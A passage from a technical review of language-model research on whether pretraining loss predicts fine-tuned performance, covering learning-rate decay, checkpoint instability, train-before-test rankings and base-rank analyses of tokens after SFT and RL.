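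Rofin and colleagues conclude that decay drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone, but they say their evidence is correlational. They also didn't measure how well the models performed the new task on held-out examples. A checkpoint that forgets more can still end up better if it started far enough ahead.

Springer and colleagues' small models complicate this account. Each was trained on its own schedule, which lowered the learning rate to zero, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive, so the final learning rate can't explain the difference. However, a longer schedule of the same shape also spends more steps at low learning rates, so this test doesn't fully separate the effect of decay from that of training time.

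In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of decay more directly by comparing a constant learning rate with six decaying schedules on the same amount of data. The table shows how the constant rate did against the best decaying schedule on each measure.

| Model | Validation loss | Average score before SFT | Average score after SFT |
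|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

In every row, the constant rate gave a worse base model and a better fine-tuned one. The same was true in three more comparisons that added a stage of pretraining on selected data. The advantages after SFT are small, and 0.3 points alone would mean little, but all of them favor the constant rate. Across the seven schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, sharper models tended to score lower after SFT, with a correlation of −0.71.

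Watts and colleagues found a similar trade-off with shorter periods of decay. Among 60-million-parameter models, decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss, but the shortest decay they tried, 5%, gave the best balance between learning a code dataset and forgetting.

Learning-rate decay therefore probably explains a good part of the overtraining effect. It also biases loss comparisons between checkpoints from different stages of a run, because some of the late fall in loss comes from the lower learning rate and may not survive fine-tuning.

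Which checkpoint is best may also depend on the fine-tuning method. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) again found that ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results as pretraining got longer. The decline was smaller when they mixed pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data or moved gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one.

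### Abilities that disappear and return

Overtraining is a slow trend, but a single ability can collapse and recover while the loss keeps falling. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with many released checkpoints. The test sentences mention two people and then repeat one name, as in "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

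Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose between the two names with about chance accuracy. Its accuracy had fallen to 32% by step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. Loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 to 2.68 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Dahiya and Blondin also found the dip in accuracy in all nine additional training runs they examined, which varied the random seed, the data order or the starting weights.

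Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens, copy the repeated name into the prediction. The head that later suppresses this name was barely active at step 2,000. When they transplanted that head's final weights into the early checkpoints of three models, the preference for the right name rose by 35% to 68% of its total improvement over training. A model can thus get worse at a task because it has learned only one of the mechanisms the task requires.

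At the low point, the right name had an average probability of 1.2% and the wrong one 2.4%, with average ranks of about 29 and 15 in the whole vocabulary. The right name would seldom have been the top prediction, but its average probability was still about half the wrong name's. If the candidate-set hypothesis is right, SFT should easily reverse this gap, though Dahiya and Blondin didn't fine-tune the models. The dip also came within the first 2% of training, and developers wouldn't normally stop that early.

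Similar swings occur much later in larger models. Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of OLMo3-32B checkpoints on simple sums swung between 81% and 0%, and they also tested whether the swings affect fine-tuning. In one test they fine-tuned checkpoints on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, then asked for the city's name. In another they fine-tuned on insecure code and checked whether the model also gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. Results varied sharply between checkpoints in both tests. The same insecure code made some checkpoints more harmful and others slightly safer.

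They then used their simple prompts to choose checkpoints for more realistic post-training. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens had done consistently well on the prompts, and the one at 4.9 trillion had done consistently badly. After SFT on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer (53% against 21%). The earlier checkpoint also generalized better than the run's final checkpoint, although further pretraining had improved performance on tasks like those in the post-training data.

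Wen and colleagues chose these two checkpoints as extremes, so their 6.5-point gap isn't typical. GPQA also has only a few hundred questions, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Still, the checkpoint that did better on the prompts before any post-training also did better on GPQA afterwards, even though the prompts test very different tasks. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining and didn't show the swings.

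The swings don't look like step-to-step noise. One more training step barely changed the results, even at a high learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints only partly smoothed out the swings. Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods compete with shallow ones for limited space in the model, and that recent training data determines which wins.

### Checkpoint noise and what a single run can show

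Ordinary fluctuations between checkpoints are smaller but still large enough to reverse a close comparison. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining on Japanese, English and code. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 0.6 points for the average score across all tasks and 2.9 points for multiple-choice questions alone. Larger models weren't reliably steadier, and many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong late in training.

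If two checkpoints vary independently by these amounts, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the overall average and 4.1 for multiple choice. A two-point gap would be hard to attribute to noise in a broad average, but noise could easily produce one in a single category like multiple choice. These figures come from base models, so they are only a rough guide to the noise after fine-tuning.

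Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't remove this noise. Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs for each OLMo-1B checkpoint, which reduces the randomness of fine-tuning but doesn't remove any peculiarity of the checkpoint itself. The decline's persistence over several checkpoints is better evidence that it is real. Nishida and colleagues found that averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints made base-model scores steadier and slightly higher, so a team could compare these averages instead of single checkpoints.

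Even a clear trend in one run may not hold in another. Sun and Dredze point out in *Amuro and Char* (2024) that few developers release intermediate checkpoints, and their own study of pretraining and fine-tuning also relied on OLMo-1B. So much of the evidence from realistic models comes from the same run. One run can disprove the claim that lower loss always gives a better fine-tuned model, but it can't show how often the claim fails.

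Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much generalization after fine-tuning depends on the random seed alone. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them, then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles. Each fine-tuning example used cities from only one region, either the Americas or the rest of the world, and the test examples mixed the two. Final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but the models' best accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

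Lower loss was associated with better generalization, but only weakly, with a correlation of −0.41. The 27 runs with the lowest loss included two of the 15 that reached 30% accuracy, about what random selection would give. The task is artificial, and seeds may matter less in large models trained on varied text. But a developer who has trained only one large model cannot tell whether its seed was lucky.

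## Studies in which perplexity does predict fine-tuned performance

Perplexity has predicted fine-tuned performance well in studies where the models differed greatly in amount of pretraining. A team choosing among published models of many sizes is closer to those studies than to the one by Zeng and colleagues, who compared 50 variants of a single model.

### The same fine-tuning for 61 models

Benchmarks often rank models differently, even when they test similar skills. One likely reason is that some models saw more test-like material during training. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. They fine-tuned 61 open models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The 61 original models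 came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Pythia, and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 37 were base models and 24 were already instruction-tuned.

Each fine-tuning run made five passes through at most 50,000 examples, using the best of three learning rates. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and only two required the model to write out an answer.

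Zhang and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. Fine-tuning raised the average τ between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs ranked in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a weaker kind of preparation, raised the average only to 0.61.

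They then compared the benchmark rankings with perplexity on three collections of text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen: Wikipedia articles, abstracts of scientific papers, and questions from the Stack Exchange forums.

| Models | Perplexity measured | Benchmarks measured | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Before fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning | 0.48 | 74% |
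| All | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | 0.74 | 87% |
| Base only | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | 0.78 | 89% |
| Instruction-tuned only | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | 0.51 | 76% |

In about 89% of pairs of base models, the model with lower perplexity on general text before fine-tuning also performed better after fine-tuning, compared with 33% to 38% of pairs in the 50-variant study. This base-model result is the most relevant to a team choosing what to fine-tune.

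These figures exclude the Gemma family because the evaluation software measured its perplexity incorrectly. The software splits long texts into windows, and Gemma models predict badly when a window lacks the special token that marks the start of a text. The software measured 4.8 bits per byte for Gemma-7B on Wikipedia, compared with 1.1 for the much smaller Pythia-410M. A team that relied on this measurement would have rejected Gemma-7B, even though it was among the five best models overall after fine-tuning.

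### Pretraining loss and chess puzzles

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found an even closer link in a narrower domain. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human chess games, using a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible lines of play before choosing a move in a chess puzzle. Finally, they trained the models with RL, rewarding them only when they got every move in a puzzle right.

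The main analysis covers 36 runs with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each size pretrained for several lengths of time. Runs with lower loss on new human games tended to have a higher success rate after SFT. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, the Spearman rank correlation between loss and success rate was −0.92. According to the curve Shen and colleagues fitted, reducing the loss by 0.1 multiplies this success rate by about 2.7.

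The correlation was at least as strong after RL, ranging from −0.93 at the lowest RL compute they considered to −0.99 at the highest. They read these success rates off a line fitted to each run, which smooths out some noise. They also fitted a formula based on loss, model size and pretraining tokens to three of the four sizes and used it to predict the fourth. The typical error was under 2 percentage points for each of the three smaller sizes and 4.8 points for the largest.

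Loss also predicted pass@k after SFT, before any RL:

| k | Rank correlation with loss | Variation explained by the fitted curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.93 | 77% |
| 4 | −0.94 | 84% |
| 8 | −0.95 | 87% |
| 16 | −0.95 | 89% |

As k grows, the points follow the curve more closely, but loss ranks the models about equally well at every k. Chen and colleagues proved a coverage bound that also gets tighter with more samples, but a change from −0.93 to −0.95 is too small to be much of a test of their theory.

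Chess suits this kind of prediction because all the models had the same objective and tokenizer, and the puzzles involve the same kind of positions as the pretraining games. Shen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with ordinary text and mathematics problems, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They gave each checkpoint its own learning-rate decay, so that later checkpoints would not have lower loss simply because their learning rate was lower. Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher accuracy after SFT and RL.

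This result may be compatible with the finding by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. The longest-trained checkpoint here had seen fewer than 200 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B's decline began at around 2,500, so loss could be a good guide early in a run and a poor one much later.

### A case where fine-tuning hid large differences

Federated pretraining trains one model on data held by many organisations or devices, without collecting the data in one place. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 federated models with one trained on the same data in the ordinary way. Each of the 27 models had 16 million parameters. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 89, and the federated ones ranged from 216 to 384.

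After full fine-tuning on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, every model scored between 50.0 and 53.1. The ordinary model scored 51.9, below 20 of the 26 federated models. Across all 27 models, perplexity and GLUE score had a rank correlation of −0.25, a weak correlation in the expected direction. When Großer and colleagues froze the models and trained only a new output layer, the correlation was 0.38, so models with worse perplexity did slightly better.

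In a further test, five models of the same design but without pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6 after full fine-tuning. Pretraining had therefore contributed almost nothing to the GLUE scores, so no measure of its quality could have predicted them well. All the models were tiny, and the pretraining data came to only about 105 million tokens.

Großer and colleagues use perplexity as the standard of quality and conclude that fine-tuned scores are an unreliable way to judge pretraining. For a team that only wants the best fine-tuned model, the same results mean that perplexity is unreliable.

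### A wide range of models against a narrow one

A correlation over many models reflects every pair of models, including pairs where the better one is obvious. In the invented example below, each model size has four variants trained with different recipes.

| Parameters | Loss of the four variants | Score of each after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.90, 2.91, 2.92, 2.93 | 51, 53, 50, 52 |
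| 1.5 billion | 2.70, 2.71, 2.72, 2.73 | 58, 60, 57, 59 |
| 4 billion | 2.50, 2.51, 2.52, 2.53 | 65, 67, 64, 66 |
| 14 billion | 2.30, 2.31, 2.32, 2.33 | 72, 74, 71, 73 |

The 16 models form 120 pairs. In the 96 pairs that compare different sizes, the larger model always has both the lower loss and the higher score. In the other 24, which compare variants of the same size, the variant with the lower loss scores higher in three of the six pairs at each size, which is no better than chance. Ranking by loss is therefore correct for 108 of the 120 pairs, which gives a τ of 0.80. The Pearson correlation is −0.99.

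The τ of 0.78 for real base models could therefore occur even if perplexity didn't help choose between models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well perplexity predicts performance within one size, only how well the benchmarks agree with one another after fine-tuning. That agreement is 0.76 across all models, 0.70 for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and only 0.28 for those with 7 to 8 billion. Some size groups have as few as five models, so these values are rough.

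Low agreement between benchmarks limits how well any single score can predict them all. If two benchmarks disagree about which of two models is better, a score that ranks one model above the other must be wrong about one of the benchmarks. With an average agreement of 0.28, a score of the base model can have an average τ of at most (1 + 0.28)/2, or 0.64. We can't tell from this limit alone whether perplexity comes close to it or is useless as a predictor.

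The differences between model families suggest that pretraining compute matters. Benchmark agreement after fine-tuning was 0.88 within the Pythia family, where the largest model had about 170 times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Agreement was only 0.30 within the Yi family, where compute varied by less than a factor of two. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single factor explained 86% of the variation in fine-tuned scores, and that this factor rose with pretraining compute.

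Perplexity can predict fine-tuned performance among models of the same size, as long as they differ in some other way that strongly affects their quality. Shen and colleagues tested 14 mathematics checkpoints of the same size that differed up to twentyfold in pretraining tokens. In chess, they estimated the highest success rate that RL could eventually reach for each of ten 20-million-parameter models. These ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and their rank correlation with pretraining loss was −0.73. This correlation isn't directly comparable with the −0.92 for all 36 runs, which is for success measured before RL.

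The variants in the 50-variant study were the same size and had the same amount of additional training, so the differences in perplexity came from the recipe. The same is true of the comparisons of weight decay and of Muon with AdamW at a fixed data budget. Perplexity seems to predict fine-tuned performance well when a model has improved because of more compute, but much less reliably when the recipe has changed. This distinction accounts for most of the conflict between the studies, though nobody has yet tested it by varying compute and recipe separately in one large experiment.

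### Different objectives and tokenizers

Differences in tokenizers don't explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues compared model families with different tokenizers, using bits per byte to make the comparison fair, and still found a strong link between perplexity and fine-tuned performance.

Differences in training objective matter more. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the τ between initial perplexity and fine-tuned performance was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text, so perplexity underrates instruction-tuned models. Fine-tuning every model on the general text before measuring its perplexity there can correct much of this. When Zhang and colleagues did so, the τ with fine-tuned benchmark scores was 0.74 for base and instruction-tuned models together.

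*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* includes a comparison of eight models with 150 million parameters, all trained on the same text. Seven were trained with changes such as random wrong tokens in the input or predicting the text backwards. All seven had lower next-token loss than the unmodified model and higher average accuracy on five benchmarks. Among the seven, the model with lower loss was more accurate in only 12 of 21 pairs, with two ties. The models were not fine-tuned before testing, and differences of a point or two may be noise in models this small.

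But mixed objectives can't be the whole explanation, because in the 50-variant study perplexity predicted fine-tuned performance just as poorly among the variants trained only on next-token prediction.

### Perplexity on task text and on general text

How well perplexity predicts fine-tuned performance depends on both the task and the text used to measure it. In the train-before-test experiments, base-model perplexity on Stack Exchange questions had a τ of 0.82 with fine-tuned performance on grade-school mathematics, compared with 0.66 for perplexity on Wikipedia. For questions about everyday physical situations, τ was higher for Wikipedia (0.93) than for Stack Exchange (0.77). Measuring perplexity on text that resembles the task may therefore help, and Patel and colleagues go further by scoring models on expert-written solutions.

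Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained over 1,000 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. For many models and tasks, a base model improved more when fine-tuned on datasets on which it had lower perplexity. Perplexity predicted the improvement better than the similarity in meaning between the training data and the test did. This result compares datasets for a given model, so it can help a team choose training data for a model it already has. It doesn't show that the model with the lowest perplexity on a dataset will gain most from it.

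In the federated study, measuring perplexity on text closer to the task probably wouldn't have made it a much better predictor of fine-tuned performance. Großer and colleagues also measured their models' perplexity on the text of the GLUE tasks, and the models ranked much as they had on the original perplexity, with a correlation of 0.93. The federated model with the worst perplexity on the GLUE text, 1,525, had the lowest GLUE score, but the next worst, at 1,100, scored 52.5, higher than the ordinary model's score.

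### How much fine-tuning data the models get

Fine-tuning on a lot of data might let a weak base model catch up. To test this, Großer and colleagues fine-tuned five of their models on smaller random samples of the GLUE training data.

| Share of the training data used | Range of GLUE scores |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45.3 to 47.4 |
| 1% | 33.9 to 44.7 |
| 0.1% | 30.5 to 37.3 |

With 1% of the fine-tuning data, the scores spread out but still didn't follow perplexity. The federated model with the lowest perplexity had the lowest score at both 1% and 0.1%. Much of the spread at 1% comes from one task, recognising paraphrases, where scores ranged from 11 to 76. A simple average of the other tasks ranges only from about 33 to 36. With five models and such erratic results, the experiment can't show whether perplexity would become more useful with less fine-tuning data.

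More post-training does not always hide differences in pretraining. In the chess experiments, the link between pretraining loss and success grew stronger with more RL. In the train-before-test experiments, it remained strong after training on up to 50,000 examples per task. Perplexity seems to predict fine-tuned performance when pretraining gives the model something it can't easily learn from the fine-tuning data alone. A team can check this by fine-tuning a copy of the model with random weights. If that copy does about as well as the pretrained candidates, their perplexities are irrelevant to choosing between them.

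## Where a fine-tuned model's tokens ranked in the base model

If fine-tuning mostly promotes tokens that were already likely, the tokens a fine-tuned model chooses should have ranked near the top in its base model. Researchers can check this after training by having the fine-tuned model answer a prompt, feeding the prompt and answer to the base model, and recording the rank the base model gives each token of the answer, known as its base rank. As with any reference answer, scoring takes a single pass through the base model.

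Suppose a fine-tuned model answers the earlier question about Australia's capital with "Great question! It is Canberra."

| Token | Great | question | ! | It | is | Canberra | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rank | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Five of these seven tokens already ranked first in the base model. Fine-tuning moved "Great" up from 60th place, which changed only the tone, and "Canberra" up from second, which made the answer correct.

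### Base ranks in chat models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced this analysis to find out what turns a base model into a chat assistant. They compared Llama-2-7b, a base model from Meta, with its chat version on 1,000 requests, and sorted the chat model's tokens into three classes:

| Class | Base rank | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1 | 77.7% |
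| Marginal | 2 or 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | Below 3 | 7.8% |

The shifted tokens were mostly related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, usually ranked first in the base model. The two models' predictions also became more similar later in an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that the chat model's knowledge came mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly taught it an assistant's style.

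The high share of unshifted tokens is weak evidence for this, because most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict. Once a model has written "Thank you for", almost any English language model will rank the next few words highly. The 77.7% would be more informative if it were compared with the same figure for text by an unrelated writer.

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, repeated the analysis with larger models, including Llama-2-70b. They found that over 80% of the shifted tokens fell at positions where the base model was uncertain, meaning that its top token had a probability below 0.5. Only 11% of all positions were this uncertain. They then let the base model write most of an answer and had a small chat model supply a word whenever the base model was similarly uncertain (the exact threshold varied). On 11 benchmarks, Llama-2-70b averaged 33.8 alone and the small chat model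 42.5. Together they averaged 57.9, slightly above the 56.7 of Llama-2-70b's own chat version. Some of the supplied words probably ranked below third in the base model, but it could still continue the answer well from them.

### Positions where RL changed the prediction

*Sparse but Critical*, by the Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-trained versions on answers that the RL models wrote to AIME 2024, a set of hard competition math problems. One version was trained with SimpleRL, a recipe based on GRPO, and the other with DAPO, which lets probabilities change more freely. To avoid counting easy tokens, the team looked only at positions where the base and RL models' distributions differed strongly, which it defined as a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1. This divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

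At these positions, over 80% of the DAPO model's first choices and over 90% of the SimpleRL model's were in the base model's top three. Both figures include the roughly 30% of first choices that the base model also ranked first, since a distribution can change a lot without changing its first choice. Of the first choices that did change, at least about 70% of DAPO's and 85% of SimpleRL's ranked second or third in the base model.

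The fine-tuned models rarely promoted tokens from far down the base model's list. About 5% of the DAPO model's first choices at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of the SimpleRL model's did. The team notes that these rare promotions might still matter for accuracy, and the stronger model made more of them.

RL sometimes promotes tokens with very low base probabilities, and how often it does so depends on the algorithm. GRPO and DAPO both limit how much a single update can raise a token's probability, but DAPO's limit is looser. A smaller model trained with the upper limit at a factor of 1.28 promoted more of these tokens than it did with the limit at 1.2. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an RL variant called RLRT that encourages exploration. Where predictions had changed strongly, RLRT made a token with a base probability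 below 0.001 the first choice more than ten times as often as two other RL methods did.

These studies examined models that training had already improved. If a base model had never sampled the right tokens, RL would probably have failed, leaving no improved model to analyse. The analysis also includes tokens from wrong answers, and even the DAPO model got fewer than half of its AIME 2024 attempts right. To show that high base ranks predict success, researchers would have to measure the ranks of candidate tokens before training and include failed runs.

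### Replacing the base model's tokens

A token that ranked high in the base model was available to it, but choosing that token may not have improved the answer. To test this, the Qwen Pilot Team had the base model write answers but drew the token from the RL model wherever the two models diverged by more than a set amount. They also ran the reverse test, putting base-model tokens into the RL model's answers. The table gives the average number of tokens changed per answer.

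| RL recipe and test | Base accuracy → with RL tokens | Tokens changed | RL accuracy → with base tokens | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8% → over 25% | 38 | 26% → under 8.3% | 29 |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5% → over 14% | 13 | 13% → under 4% | 31 |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8% → over 44% | 280 | 45% → under 8.5% | 173 |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5% → over 33% | 230 | 32% → under 4.5% | 181 |

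The changed tokens made up between 1.5% and 10% of an answer. Accuracy rose or fell gradually as the team allowed more changes, so the gain didn't depend on a single token. The base-model tokens that lowered the RL model's accuracy mostly looked reasonable, and some meant much the same as the tokens they replaced.

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar experiment, with exceptions on a few problems. On these, replacing a small number of the base model's tokens with RL tokens lowered its accuracy, which recovered only with more replacements. In some of these cases, the base model seemed unable to continue coherently from an unfamiliar token choice.

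Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, had base models answer the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 using greedy decoding. At each position, they recorded the base model's rank for the RL model's top token. In four pairs of models, the two models' top tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions, where the RL model's top token had an average base rank between 2.1 and 2.4. The paper's table shows that about 1% to 3% of these tokens ranked outside the base model's top five, although its text says none did.

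Measuring ranks on the base model's text can miss unusual tokens that the RL model would choose only after an unusual beginning, because that text never departs from what the base model would have written.

Akgül and colleagues then switched to the RL model's token at every disagreement, which reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly. But greedy decoding guarantees this result for any two models. If the output takes the RL model's first choice wherever the two models differ, every token is the RL model's first choice, so the output is the RL model's own answer. The experiment is useful because it shows how few tokens had to change.

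Their control is more informative. At the same positions, they inserted a random alternative from the base model's top 20, and accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse. The candidate-set hypothesis requires the *right* token to be among the likely ones, so that training can select it. If random candidates had worked as well, RL's gain might have come from disrupting the base model's usual output at uncertain points, regardless of which tokens were available. Their failure suggests that the particular token matters. It also means that having the right token in the top 20 helps little until training selects it.

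The control is rather harsh, though, because a token ranked 20th can have almost no probability, so some of the random choices may have been nonsense. In another test, Akgül and colleagues used the RL model's token wherever the base model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, passed a threshold. This left some disagreements uncorrected, so the test could have failed. The result matched the RL model in one pair, came close in another and clearly improved on the base model in the other two.

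Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer control in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of that model trained with GRPO. Where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions, they used the RL model's first choice. Everywhere else they sampled from the base model, so the output could differ from the RL model's answer. For the control, they started the answer with "Alright", as the RL model does, but used the base model's first choice wherever the two disagreed after that.

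| Method | Accuracy on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then the base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| RL model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The RL tokens recovered about 90% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). The base model's own first choices added only 1.5 points to the effect of "Alright", so most of the benefit came from the RL model's particular choices. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait", which the RL model uses often, didn't reproduce the benefit. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% and the RL model 61.4%, probably because sampling from the base model kept the answers more varied.

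In all these experiments, the trained model determines which token to insert and usually where. With that guidance, the base model can carry out a solution, but its chance of finding the same path alone may be tiny. DAPO needed 280 changed tokens per answer on AIME 2024. If all of them had ranked second in the base model, each would have had a probability of at most one half, and the base model would have chosen all 280 less than once in 10⁸⁴ attempts. Yet it answered correctly in 8% of its attempts, because other wordings and methods also work. We therefore can't infer the probability of a right answer from token ranks.

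Akgül and colleagues also tried to improve the base model without using an RL model. They sampled 20 answers to each of 150 problems and kept 50 problems on which the base model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They then trained a small set of added weights to make tokens from correct answers more likely and tokens from wrong answers less likely, but only at high-entropy positions. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 50.2%, compared with 49.6% for a SimpleRL model. Training on the correct answers alone reached 39.8%. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than a high base rank, because all the training text came from the base model. It shows that making wrong candidates less likely can matter as much as making right ones more likely.

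### Opening tokens

Much of the difference between base and RL models comes at the start of an answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. Starting Olmo-3-7B's answers with a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. Starting Qwen3-14B's answers with "Alright," raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%.

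The researchers found these openings without an RL model or any reference answers. They listed 20 openings that the base model was likely to produce, sampled several answers after each, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed with each other most often. Ordinary RL raised the probability of the same openings from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The extra text these openings produce doesn't fully explain the gain in accuracy, since some other openings led to answers that were twice as long but less accurate than answers with no fixed opening.

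"Okay" worked almost as well without the full stop and blank line, reaching 74.9%. But it ranked 542nd on average directly after the prompt. The full stop with a blank line ranked second there, and "Okay" was the most likely token after it. A small candidate set would therefore include "Okay" after that punctuation but miss it directly after the prompt.

Ranks can also mislead when they depend on earlier text that the base model would rarely have written. Suppose a fine-tuned model starts a 1,000-token answer with "Okay", which the base model would almost never do, and the base model ranks every later token first. The base model would almost never write this answer, but 99.9% of its tokens are unshifted, so it may look as if fine-tuning changed almost nothing.

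Wang and colleagues also edited the training data. They repeated a later stage of Olmo's pretraining from an earlier checkpoint, with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. In the resulting model, the probability of "Okay" after the full stop and blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. The model still got 38.3% of MATH-500 problems right when they supplied the opening with "Okay". Starting with "Chicken" worked about as well, at 37.2%, compared with 2.4% when they trained on the unedited data.

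So a model can have an ability even when the token that brings it out is extremely unlikely. The low probability still matters for fine-tuning, because RL would need about two million samples on average to produce "Okay" once in that position, whereas SFT could teach the model to use it from examples.

An opening doesn't always recover most of RL's gain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the opening "Alright" alone recovered only 35% of the gain, and later choices contributed more. Their AIME problems were harder than most of MATH-500, their model was smaller, and they limited answers to 8,192 tokens, about a quarter of the limit Wang and colleagues used. Any of these could explain the difference.

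A longer opening can also contain more of the solution. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave base models the first 20 tokens, about one sentence, of answers from models that had only the strongest part of the RL update. This brought the base models' accuracy close to that of models with the full RL update.

### Base ranks after SFT and distillation

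SFT and distillation usually promote more low-ranked tokens than RL does. In the most controlled comparison, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems. For SFT they used correct worked solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and for RL they rewarded correct final answers. SFT moved tokens further from their base ranks than RL did, with substantial shifts at many positions. On mathematics problems, RL shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT shifted many kinds of words, including many irrelevant to the task.

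The Qwen Pilot Team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. At strongly diverging positions, the SFT model's top token fell outside the base model's top three more often than the DAPO model's did, and more often had a very low base probability. Cai and colleagues also found that SFT and distilled models produced far more tokens that the base model didn't rank first than RL models did. The base model's perplexity was about the same on solutions from RL models as on its own, but clearly higher on solutions from the SFT and distilled models.

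Lin and colleagues saw no such gap between their chat models. They report shifted shares of 5% to 7% in all three pairs, although their average for Llama 2 is slightly higher, at 7.8%. Two of the fine-tuned models were trained with SFT only. The third, Llama 2's chat version, was trained with both SFT and RL from human preferences, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two methods.

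Part of the difference in the mathematics studies may come from who wrote the training text. SFT trained the models to imitate another model's solutions, including their style, whereas RL used the base model's own samples. Cai and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. The average size of the weight changes was 21.2 in a model distilled on a teacher's text and 1.5 in one distilled on its own text, compared with 0.01 for DAPO. However, the models differed in base model and training data, and the size of the weight changes doesn't show how the base model ranked the tokens. A cleaner test would compare base ranks after SFT on a model's own correct answers with those after RL on the same problems.

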